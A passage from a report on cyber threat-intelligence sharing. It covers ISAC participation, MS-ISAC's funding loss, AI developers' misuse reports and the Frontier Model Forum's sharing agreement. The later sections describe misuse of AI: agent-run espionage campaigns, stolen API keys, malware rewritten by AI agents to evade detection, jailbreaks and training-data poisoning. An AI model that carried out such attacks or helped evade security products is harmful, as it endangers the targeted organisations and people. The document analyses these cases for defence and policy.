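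None of these records shows how many organisations used the indicators. CISA also distributes them through ISACs, commercial products and other intermediaries, whose customers do not appear in the participant count. For the 2020 report, the auditors interviewed 17 participants. Eleven said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do, and five called the program effective or helpful. In 2025 the auditors contacted 135 participants and heard from only 10, all private. Those 10 described AIS as useful and effective, but participants who find the service useless may be less likely to reply.

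### Two communities with detailed logs

Researchers have been able to examine individual contributions more closely in two communities outside the ISAC system. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (Gillard, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) analyses the full history of a sharing platform run by Luxembourg's computer incident response center. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) follows the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group formed in March 2020 to track criminals exploiting the pandemic.

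| Group and period | Members | Contributors | Contribution rate | Output of the ten largest contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg platform, up to February 2022 | 1,908 organisations | 485 | 25% | 67% |
| Coalition's submission group, up to July 2020 | 738 users | 47 | 6% | 90% |

The rates aren't directly comparable with each other or with the 1% and 4% for AIS. In Luxembourg, an organisation counts as a contributor if it shared at least one threat report with the whole community over more than six years, while the AIS figures cover a single year. The longer the period, the more organisations will have contributed at least once.

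In Luxembourg, how much a member contributed had little to do with how many users it had on the platform. The second-largest contributor had two users and supplied 14% of all reports. Another organisation with a single user supplied 1,141 reports, slightly more than one with 56 users. Gillard and colleagues fitted the distribution with a power law, in which the share of organisations with more than x reports falls in proportion to x^(−0.54). Under this fit, if 100 organisations have each shared more than 10 reports, about 29 will have shared more than 100 and about 8 more than 1,000. Because the decline is so slow, a handful of very large contributors supply most of the reports.

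Gillard and colleagues point out that the other 1,423 organisations, which look like free-riders, may have shared reports privately in smaller groups, which the data do not show. The researchers also could not see who had read or used a report. The dates can mislead too, because many organisations ran the software privately at first and uploaded their whole history when they joined. The record therefore includes reports from 2008, years before the community opened. A member that uploaded a large archive once and then stopped would still rank as a major contributor.

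The volunteer coalition removed several usual obstacles to contributing. Anyone could join its online chat, its blocklist was free, and its founders had asked companies to set competition aside during the emergency. More than 4,000 people and organisations signed up within three months. However, members had to join a separate group on AlienVault OTX, a free sharing platform, to submit indicators in bulk. Bouwman and colleagues downloaded every submission to that group and found 47 contributors, about 1% of the coalition's membership. The two most productive contributors ran automated searches of newly registered domains on a fixed schedule.

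*Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization*, published in October 2020 by Sophos, the security company where the coalition's founder worked, gives a different impression. It reports that "hundreds of volunteers" submitted indicators through AlienVault. Many new people may have begun submitting after July, but the coalition's public chat had slowed to a few posts a day by then. More likely, Sophos counted everyone with access to the group. An organiser who sees a list of 738 names could easily make that mistake, so organisers' estimates are a poor substitute for logs.

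Very little of what the volunteers submitted reached the public. To avoid blocking innocent websites, the coalition checked each domain with VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from dozens of security scanners. The coalition automatically accepted a domain only if at least ten scanners already considered it malicious. About 5% of the domains that users submitted passed, and they made up barely 1% of the final blocklist. Security companies supplied most of the rest. The rule also made it harder to accept the volunteers' most useful finds, domains that nobody had noticed before, because few or no scanners would have flagged them yet.

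The blocklist still added to existing defences. A browser maker, registrar or other company had already acted against 58% of its domains before the coalition listed them. For domains that referred to the pandemic, this was true of only 25%, so the coalition listed most of these first. However, they made up only 1.4% to 3.6% of the list.

The list also had far more users than contributors. By May 2020, more than 60,000 network addresses had downloaded it. An address isn't necessarily an organisation, and a download doesn't prove that anyone blocked anything. Still, most of these users had probably never joined the coalition. The coalition had little reason to worry about free-riding, because it wanted as many people as possible to use the list.

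### Whether a missing report matters

Earlier comparisons of threat feeds, summarised by Bouwman and colleagues, suggest that members of a sharing group often see different attacks. If so, the group loses more when most members share nothing than it would if they all saw the same attacks. Most entries in a typical feed appear in no other feed, whether it is a free blocklist, a closed industry exchange or one of the most expensive commercial products. In one case, anti-phishing companies missed many of the fake sites aimed at their own customers, even though their competitors had found them.

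Low overlap makes a member's failure to share more harmful, because other members may not be able to supply what that member has seen. But a unique entry isn't necessarily valuable. It may be a mistake, or a domain that the attacker used against one target and will never use again.

Overlap can also be high when feeds copy from each other. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves US state and local governments, reviewed its sources in 2024 and dropped or restricted several. *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, published by the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, reports that some federal sources had supplied more than 35% of the incoming data, but on average less than 2% of their material was both unique and shareable. MS-ISAC lost almost nothing by removing them, and its members got fewer false alarms.

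*Beyond Free Riding* (2017) proposes judging contributors by whether their indicators are correct, relevant and useful to others. In tests on antivirus data, the members who contributed most by volume did not always contribute the best information. The rankings from AIS and Luxembourg are based on volume, so some of the most helpful members may rank near the bottom.

### When the Multi-State ISAC began charging

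For more than 20 years, federal money let MS-ISAC offer free membership to states, cities, school districts, public hospitals and other local bodies. After the government announced a $10 million cut in March 2025, the Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, kept the services going with its own emergency funds. CISA's agreement to support MS-ISAC ended on 30 September, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* told members that services would stop on that date unless it began charging fees.

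Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories, when its federal funding ended. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a loss of 70%. The article also breaks down the remaining members by who pays.

| Members in June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| States and territories | 23 |
| Local bodies with their own membership | about 2,700 |
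| Local bodies covered by a state's payment | 2,895 |

More than half of the remaining members therefore belong because a state paid for them. Fifteen states have bought memberships that cover all their local governments. The operator also helps small members, and 254 of the 1,592 with annual budgets below $25 million pay a reduced fee or nothing. Liu and colleagues proposed that large members compensate small ones to keep them in a common pool. The states are doing something similar, though for public safety and not to get better information in return.

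Most of the decline seems to have happened early. Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026) counted 24 paying states and territories in February, including eight that had paid only for their own agencies, along with about 3,000 individual organisations. The June figures are close to these, although the two counts may use slightly different categories.

Members left for different reasons. Washington State had a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky decided after a review that membership wasn't worth the money. Other states had already passed their budgets when the fees arrived. Some of the lost members may never have used the center much. Thousands of local governments had neither paid nor cancelled by June, and the operator had begun removing them, starting with those that used few of its services. The center's automated indicator feeds had a little over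 7,500 subscribers when membership was still free or had only recently stopped being free. Even if every subscriber was a separate member, more than half of the 18,574 members did not take the feeds, though they may have read the center's email alerts or called it during an incident.

The center lost 70% of its members, but John Gilligan, who heads its operator, the Center for Internet Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the center's threat information was as good as before. He has an obvious interest in saying so while recruiting members who now have to pay, but the equipment figures partly support him. In June the center was still receiving data from nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors on government networks and about 400,000 computers and other devices running its security software, both down only slightly.

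This is probably because most of the data came from a minority of members that had bought monitoring services. The federal government had funded about 200 of the 1,100 sensors, and members had acquired the rest. Since there were originally 18,574 members, at most about 6% of them can have hosted a sensor, and fewer if some hosted several. Most of the governments that left had no sensors, so their departure removed many recipients of data but few sources.

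They may still have lost a good deal of protection. Members that leave no longer receive the center's alerts, indicators or help with incidents, and they may find cyber insurance harder to get because insurers consider ISAC membership. The remaining members also get a more automated service. The center cut staff, and new members now navigate an online portal on their own instead of having someone introduce them.

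The Multi-State ISAC's experience is good evidence that small public bodies are sensitive to price. It is much weaker evidence about why they do or don't contribute, because the fee changed the cost of joining but not the burden of reporting. Free access doesn't guarantee participation either, since AIS never charged a fee and still lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024.

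The federal government has continued to influence who can afford the fees. Its cybersecurity grant program for state and local governments at first barred them from spending the money on MS-ISAC services. In July 2026 FEMA, the agency in charge, said they could buy individual services but not a membership that bundled several, because it could not tell whether the combined price was reasonable. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) also mentions a bill from Senator Mark Warner to restore the center's annual funding. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announces that the grants can now pay for membership too, which is hard to reconcile with the July rule unless FEMA later relaxed it.

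Not every eligible organisation joins when its state pays for membership. GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* reports that Texas's purchase made more than 6,000 public bodies eligible. The center's June count shows only 2,895 local members through all fifteen paying states combined. Most of the eligible bodies in Texas had probably not signed up, although membership would have cost them nothing.

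### Silent small members

A rural school district that belongs to MS-ISAC through its state, blocks whatever the center tells it to block and never reports anything is a free-rider by the usual definition. But it receives malicious emails like everyone else, and because threat feeds overlap so little, some of those emails might be new to the center. If every member assumed its own reports wouldn't be missed, the center would have to depend on a few large contributors, and AIS lost nearly all its volume when one such contributor stopped sharing.

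There is an equally good case that the center exists for members like this district. Congress subsidised free memberships for two decades to keep schools, water systems and emergency lines running, not to collect reports from school districts. The district may have one technician, who also repairs the printers, and her time may be better spent installing updates than writing up attacks. If the district hosts a sensor, it contributes every day without writing anything.

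I find the second answer more convincing for a public center like MS-ISAC, where governments pay for protection and sensors supply much of the data. It's less convincing for a group like MELANI-net, whose members are senior security managers and get their most useful information from each other. A large bank with thirty analysts also has less excuse for reporting nothing than the school district does. But size alone doesn't determine who contributes, since some of the most productive members in Luxembourg had only one or two people on the platform.

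It matters whether a silent member had something useful that it could have sent without too much work or expense, but neither surveys nor logs have measured this well. One practical way to find out would be to make reporting easier and see who starts. DHS OIG found that smaller agencies and companies could write up a threat and email it but lacked the staff and software to convert it into the format that AIS required. If CISA accepted the emails and did the conversion itself, it could see which silent participants had not been reporting because of the format.

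## What AI companies' misuse reports show

AI developers publish part of their threat intelligence in misuse reports, which describe malicious users a company found and what it did about them. Like the case reports doctors write about unusual patients, misuse reports can show that something happens and how. But even a large number of them can't show how common it is, because the authors choose which cases to include. Anyone can read a misuse report, including attackers and companies that publish nothing of their own.

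### The paired reports of February 2024

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft each wrote about the same five government-linked hacking groups, which had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) is a short summary. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) contains most of the detail.

| Group | Linked to | Main uses of the models |
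|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Research on satellite communications and radar, help with scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on defence and North Korea, reading about known software flaws, drafting deceptive emails |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Drafting deceptive emails, writing code, learning how to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools, scripts, text for deceptive messages |
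| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies, fixing code |

Microsoft tracked more than 300 groups of attackers through their online identities and the infrastructure they use, such as servers. It passed information about these groups to OpenAI, which looked for them among its users and closed the accounts it found. Without that help, OpenAI might have overlooked some of them, because questions about radar and requests for help sorting files also come from students and programmers every day. Such a request is more suspicious if it comes from a server that Russian military intelligence uses.

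Microsoft had its own reasons to keep attackers off OpenAI's service, however. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's models, and in its post it wrote of protecting "our mutual customers". The case is good evidence that a developer can learn a lot from a company that watches attackers' infrastructure, but it is weak evidence about whether independent rivals such as OpenAI and Google would help each other in the same way.

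In principles it published the same day, Microsoft did promise to "promptly notify" other companies if it detects a known attacker using their AI services, and to share relevant data with them. Those companies can then check the findings and decide what to do under their own rules. Microsoft asked for nothing in return, so a developer that never shares anything would still get the warnings. It also said it would tell the public about its actions under these principles "as appropriate", which is too vague to let outsiders check how many warnings it has sent.

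OpenAI and Microsoft both thought the models had helped the attackers only a little. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public tools without AI could already do, which matched earlier tests it had run with outside experts. Microsoft found no significant attacks that used the models and no particularly novel techniques. The model refused to help Salmon Typhoon with code that might have been malicious.

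Neither post gave the hashes, domain names or network addresses that a bank could have put into its firewall. Microsoft instead sorted the behaviour into nine categories, such as "LLM-supported social engineering", and worked with MITRE to add them to the public catalogues that security staff use to describe attacks. Shared terms make it easier to compare cases from different companies. But some categories are very broad, and one includes getting help with basic scripts, which probably also describes many legitimate programmers on the service.

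### Leads to and from Meta

OpenAI's reports soon covered propaganda and fraud as well as hacking. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) came out that October, in a year of many national elections. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) followed in February with eight cases, several of which involved exchanging information with another company.

In one case, OpenAI banned accounts that were translating and writing messages for a romance scam, then shared its findings with other companies. Meta investigated and traced the activity to what appeared to be a new scam compound in Cambodia. In another case, OpenAI used a lead from Meta to ban accounts that may have belonged to a different scam, also apparently in Cambodia. OpenAI could see the scammers writing their messages, while Meta could see what they did on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also develops AI models, but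 its contribution here came from running social media platforms.

The same report contains the clearest public evidence that sharing helped. Users with possible links to North Korea asked ChatGPT to fix code that contained web addresses where they had stored malicious programs. The addresses were new to OpenAI's investigators and to the security community. OpenAI removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and products from several security vendors now reliably detect the programs. This gave some protection to people who had never dealt with OpenAI, much as one bank's report to an ISAC helps another bank. OpenAI didn't say how many attacks the products had stopped, or how soon the attackers replaced the programs.

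### Operations that use several developers' models

Another case in the February 2025 report involved models from at least two American developers. A group of users, probably in China, had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and fix its code. According to the pitches, which OpenAI could not verify, the tool searched for plans to protest about human rights in China and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. The tool apparently ran on other companies' models. Llama, from Meta, appeared most often in its code, and one of the users also referred to models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

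Meta probably had no evidence from Llama itself. The tool's code used the model through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, so Meta had no accounts or prompts to examine. OpenAI could see the users working on the tool, but not whether anyone ever ran it. A warning to Meta could still have been useful, because the tool was supposed to collect posts from Facebook and Instagram, where Meta can look for suspicious data collection.

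By October 2025, OpenAI was finding more operations of this kind. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) described a Chinese influence operator who used different models for different steps of the work. A ban by one developer may interrupt only one step of such an operation.

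Developers' need to warn each other is more obvious when attackers steal access. Companies that build products on an AI model connect to it with an API key, a secret code that the developer also uses to bill them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that tricked an AI vendor's automated test system into revealing its keys, including keys for several developers' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which it did not get.

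A developer in this position sees an existing customer behaving strangely, because the thief's activity appears under the customer's name. The account details that normally help investigators now mislead them. If another developer recognises the thief first and shares the network addresses the thief uses, the others can search their own logs for those addresses and cancel the stolen keys. Anthropic published the addresses in this case.

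Google has a different way of learning about misuse of other companies' models because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. Google's reports draw on those investigations and on activity in its own model, Gemini. Mandiant may find traces of a competitor's chatbot on a victim's network, evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic usually can't see.

### From limited help to autonomous attacks

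The February 2024 conclusion about limited capability no longer holds for hacking. It began to look dated in the second half of 2025, although the companies' reports from that period disagreed. Anthropic (2025) described criminals who had built models into their businesses by August, including a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that created fake identities. In October, OpenAI still found that attackers mostly used AI to speed up old methods, CyberScoop reported. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) said that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while it ran.

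In November, Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which Claude carried out most of the work. AI CERTs, a certification company, says Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps and notes that some researchers wanted more independent validation. Anthropic's report is compatible with OpenAI's from October, because OpenAI described what many of its cases had in common, while Anthropic described one extreme case.

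Extreme misuse became much more common in 2026. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described productivity gains in February, but by May Google was describing "industrial-scale" use. That month it also reported the first zero-day exploit (one that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that the attacker planned to use the exploit widely and that early discovery "may have prevented" this. According to CyberInsider, the tracker's September edition described a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large operation for stealing passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

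Anthropic reported the same month that AI directly executed or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described. People chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The method Anthropic had documented in November 2025 had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to individuals. One Chinese-speaking group, whose members included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month. All of these hackers used Anthropic's less capable models. Its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, appear in the report only in one case of distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its outputs.

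One of Anthropic's cases also weakens the usual argument for sharing indicators. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products missed it. A hash of the old version may be useless by the time another company receives it, but a description of the group's methods can still help. For example, the group broke into companies that run hotel wifi to reach guests with links to Ukraine, and a hotel chain can act on that knowledge even after the malware changes.

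By the 16 November 2026 edition of its report, Google was describing a general move from simple prompting to autonomous teams of agents. In its summary of that edition, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google says the era of autonomous attacks has arrived.

Propaganda has changed less. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that OpenAI thought "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Russians ran a supposed research center in Latin America. Its local employees wrote most of its original material, apparently without knowing who they were working for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports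 to a superior, though they also produced some fake documents and scripts for fake recordings.

OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It had never given a rating that high. The Iranian operation got a 4 for placing almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but only a 2 for its social media comments. These ratings measure the whole operation, not what AI added to it. A network of human employees and articles in real publications probably mattered more than the chatbot.

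### Six reports compared

The table compares reports from February 2024 to October 2026. Its last column lists what changed after a company acted on or shared its findings.

| Report | Actors | Indicators published | Other companies credited or warned | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft together | Five state-linked hacking groups | None | Microsoft gave OpenAI leads | OpenAI closed the accounts |
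| February 2025, OpenAI alone | Scammers, propagandists, hackers, makers of a surveillance tool | Some malware addresses, through a scanning service | Meta gave and received leads | Security products now detect the malware |
| November 2025, Anthropic alone | A suspected state espionage group | None | No other developer named | Attackers of every kind were using similar methods by September 2026 |
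| August 2026, OpenAI alone | Russian operators promoting a fake research institute | Names of the website and some channels | Meta received information | Meta acted on Facebook and Instagram |
| September 2026, Anthropic alone | State, criminal and political hackers, and six other kinds of misuse | Yes, including network addresses | Unnamed partners; Microsoft's research cited | Anthropic banned accounts |
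| October 2026, OpenAI alone | Russian and Iranian propagandists | Name of the fake research center, but not of the outlets that ran the articles | Government authorities informed | OpenAI banned accounts |

Companies publish separately even when they have cooperated on a case. The best evidence that sharing has an effect comes from antivirus vendors and a social media platform rather than from AI developers, perhaps partly because those effects are easier to see. If OpenAI sent Anthropic a list of email addresses and Anthropic closed the matching accounts, neither company would have much reason to tell the public. The Frontier Model Forum's members also discuss misuse reports in private briefings, which leave no public record.

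The August 2026 case shows what a second company can add. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Meta reviewed OpenAI's information and took action against related activity on its platforms. It also found that the operators had tried to place invented papers by invented authors on real academic websites. Brandt reports this finding in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* and notes that the institute's website stayed online.

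It is harder to tell whether publicity itself changes what attackers do. OpenAI (2025) describes the return of Stop News, an operation whose websites posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. Stop News had produced an unusual number of AI-generated images until OpenAI disrupted it in October 2024. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, found that the operation's use of such images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The timing suggests that the reports or the bans had some effect. But the operators kept generating text, and they may simply have learned from the reports that the images drew attention.

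### What anyone can read, and what stays private

Misuse reports are free to read and require no membership, so a small developer in Seoul gets the same text as Google. The small developer can then learn which methods attackers have tried and check its own users for similar patterns. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for publishing. Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence office that tracked foreign influence, adds that the reports give journalists and academics leads and leave a public record of foreign propaganda. She wants AI developers to report as routinely as social media companies came to do over the past decade.

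Misuse reports become more useful as they accumulate. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese users who asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him, but the request is still evidence of what the users wanted. OpenAI's previous report had described similar harassment of Li by someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. A researcher with both reports can see that Li was targeted repeatedly, which neither case would show alone.

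The reports omit much of what another developer would need to find the same people. They rarely include the email addresses, phone numbers or payment details behind banned accounts, and they describe detection methods only loosely. A full description would help attackers evade them. Most victims are also unnamed. Anthropic refers to "an airline" and "a technology provider", and Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI didn't name the publications that ran the Iranian articles. Anonymity protects companies that did nothing wrong, but it also prevents outsiders from asking them what happened.

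Public reports are also slow. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some of the network addresses in it may have been nine months old. Old addresses can still help a company search its logs for a past break-in, but a private message sent the same day is far better for blocking an attack in progress. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but doesn't say how quickly.

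### Why banned accounts don't measure misuse

A case appears in these reports only if the company noticed the activity, decided to investigate it, found enough evidence to describe it, and chose to publish. Microsoft called its five groups a sample, picked because they best represented the methods that the industry needed to track. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. That report therefore gives no grounds for concluding that most misuse involves spies and teams of agents.

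Which cases appear in the reports depends first on where the leads come from. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's own detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources as its investigators' starting points. Partners mostly know about groups they already track, so their leads favour well-known attackers. Microsoft had already named all five groups in the 2024 reports before OpenAI closed their accounts. A new group that ran no infrastructure Microsoft recognised would have been much harder to find that way.

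In June 2026, Anthropic published a broader study of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of these accounts, or about 560, had used AI to create attack tools such as malware. The study is a better basis for comparison than a handful of memorable cases, but it covers only the accounts Anthropic caught. If Anthropic's filters detect malware more easily than polite requests for information about a company's staff, malware will look more common than it is.

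The total number of bans is just as ambiguous. Suppose 10,000 accounts misuse a model in one year, and the developer detects and bans 5% of them, or 500. The next year only 5,000 accounts misuse the model, but better tools let the developer detect and ban 16%, or 800. Bans have risen by 60% even though misuse has halved. The count can also rise because one person keeps opening new accounts, or fall because attackers have switched to keys stolen from honest customers.

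OpenAI's count of influence operations has the same problem. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI exposed 30 in the two and a half years to October 2026, an average of one a month. That rate might equally reflect how many operations use ChatGPT or how many cases a team of investigators can finish in a month.

Two developers could better estimate the total number of malicious groups by comparing their lists, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. If one developer has found 100 groups, another has found 80, and 20 are on both lists, then the first has found a quarter of the second's groups. If it has also found a quarter of all groups, there are about 400 in total, and the two developers have missed 240 of them. The real number would be higher if both tend to catch the same careless groups, or if they have been passing each other leads, since either would increase the overlap. The estimate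 would also cover only groups that use both services. Public reports leave out most of the account details needed for this comparison.

Harm is even harder to measure. Operators exaggerate in reports to their bosses, and OpenAI found that the Russian operators in its October 2026 case took credit for events they had nothing to do with. It therefore looked for outside evidence, such as fact-checks and official denials. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government's public denial is evidence that the story had spread far enough to worry officials, but it doesn't show that many people believed it.

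### Publicity and missing indicators

Misuse reports are also good advertising. Microsoft used its 2024 post to recommend its Copilot for Security, and Google used its November 2026 summary to promote Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini. A developer looks both powerful and responsible when it describes a sophisticated attack on its service and how it stopped the attack. Its report can't include attacks it never noticed, and may be less likely to include those it noticed embarrassingly late.

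OpenAI had an even more direct interest in its June 2026 cases. One cluster of Chinese accounts tried to stir up opposition to American data centers, which OpenAI needs for its business. Another was connected to a network that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI presented the activity as an attempt to test messages against "a foundation of US technological leadership", but found no evidence that the data center campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. It put the false claims about user data in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* concluded that the efforts had achieved basically nothing.

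Security staff have a more practical complaint, which is that a vivid story about an AI-run attack doesn't help them if they can't search for the attacker on their own networks. Anthropic's November 2025 report was open to this criticism because it had no hashes, domain names or network addresses. Without these details, other companies couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them, and they had little way to confirm Anthropic's account.

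The companies mostly defend publishing these reports by explaining their purpose. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that it had found no significant attacks but thought defenders should hear about "early-stage, incremental moves" by well-known groups. That early warning was worth having, given what attackers were doing two years later. OpenAI argues that openness makes everyone better prepared, and Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services. A report can serve these purposes and a commercial one too.

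The companies' published reports answer the critics better than their stated aims do. OpenAI regularly rates its cases as low impact, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to exaggerate the threat. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases, along with some facts that are unflattering to the company. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and criminals used another victim's key for about three weeks.

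Indicators also let others check a developer's account, as does research by companies that have other evidence about the same attackers. Microsoft described the hotel wifi attacks in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic alone for evidence that they took place. Microsoft's account doesn't confirm everything Anthropic wrote about the Russian group, particularly how much of the work the group's agents did, which only Anthropic could see.

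## The Frontier Model Forum agreement in documents and testimony

AI developers can privately share details they leave out of their misuse reports, such as the network addresses behind a banned account. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has offered its members a channel for this since March 2025. Outsiders know about the channel mainly from the forum's descriptions and its director's testimony to Congress. The exchanges are confidential, and the underlying agreement is not listed in the forum's *Publications*.

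### What the members signed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six signed the sharing agreement, which the forum announced on 28 March 2025. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It had also tried out briefings on material that members had already published. For example, it helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its training should make it refuse) and when OpenAI published threat intelligence reports.

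Under the agreement, members share information voluntarily and only with each other, and the information has to fit one of three categories. Vulnerabilities are exploitable flaws in a model, such as a jailbreak or a way to poison its training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, and for these, members can share indicators, methods and the names of suspects. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

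Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that all six members were party to this "side agreement" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Firms that sign can share on agreed terms, but nothing in the public descriptions requires them to send anything. So the contribution rate could be far below 100% even though every member has signed.

The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping information sharing voluntary. Its May brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government after a serious event, usually because it has to. Near misses and odd signals may fall short of the legal threshold for a report and still be worth telling other developers about. If mentioning a near miss to another member could trigger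 a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would mention fewer of them. This argument is plausible, and the founders of the ISACs reasoned in much the same way, but it also suits the companies that fund the forum.

### Would the agreement cover ordinary fraud?

The forum defines "threats" more narrowly than security staff usually do. A threat must target a model, through unauthorized access or manipulation. Much of the activity described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's misuse reports uses a model as a tool to target others.

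Suppose a man pays for a chatbot account in his own name and has the model write affectionate messages to retirees he plans to rob. Nobody has broken into the model or bypassed its safeguards. His use could be called unauthorized because it violates the developer's terms, but by that standard every breach of the terms would be a threat to the model, and the forum describes its scope as narrow. The category for dangerous capabilities doesn't fit well either. A developer might reasonably share a finding that its model could run ten thousand such scams at once, but that finding would describe the model's capabilities rather than the man's activity.

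The table applies the published definitions to this case and some others. The forum gives only examples of what each category includes, so its members may classify these cases differently.

| Case | Probably covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A scammer writes messages with his own account | No | He neither breaks into the model nor manipulates it |
| A scammer uses a stolen API key | Yes, as a threat | The access is unauthorized |
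| A scammer finds a prompt that stops the model refusing | Yes, at least the prompt | A jailbreak is a vulnerability |
| A propagandist has a model translate posts | No | The same as the first case |
| Spies have AI agents break into a power company | At least in part | Offensive hacking is a capability of concern, though the spies' identity fits less clearly |
| A foreign AI company opens thousands of false accounts to copy a model | Yes, as a threat | The access is unauthorized |

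On this reading, the agreement leaves out most of the romance scams and propaganda in OpenAI's public reports. Members can still contact each other directly about them. OpenAI gave Meta information about a Russian influence campaign in August 2026, for example, and did not need the forum to do so. The Frontier Model Forum says it chose risks that are hard to handle through channels meant for AI in general. Such channels exist for fraud and propaganda, at least among the large platforms, but a small developer that hosts a scammer after OpenAI has banned him may have none.

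### Nine permitted uses

The agreement also limits how members may use the information they receive. The May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, most of them explicitly restricted to safety and security.

| Permitted use | What a member may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection, collect indicators and profile attackers |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at spotting odd behaviour, unauthorized access or possible misuse |
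| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design tests for safety and security risks |
| Safe development of models | Fix known safety gaps, for example with synthetic training data |
| Safety research | Advance research and enable independent evaluations |
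| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |

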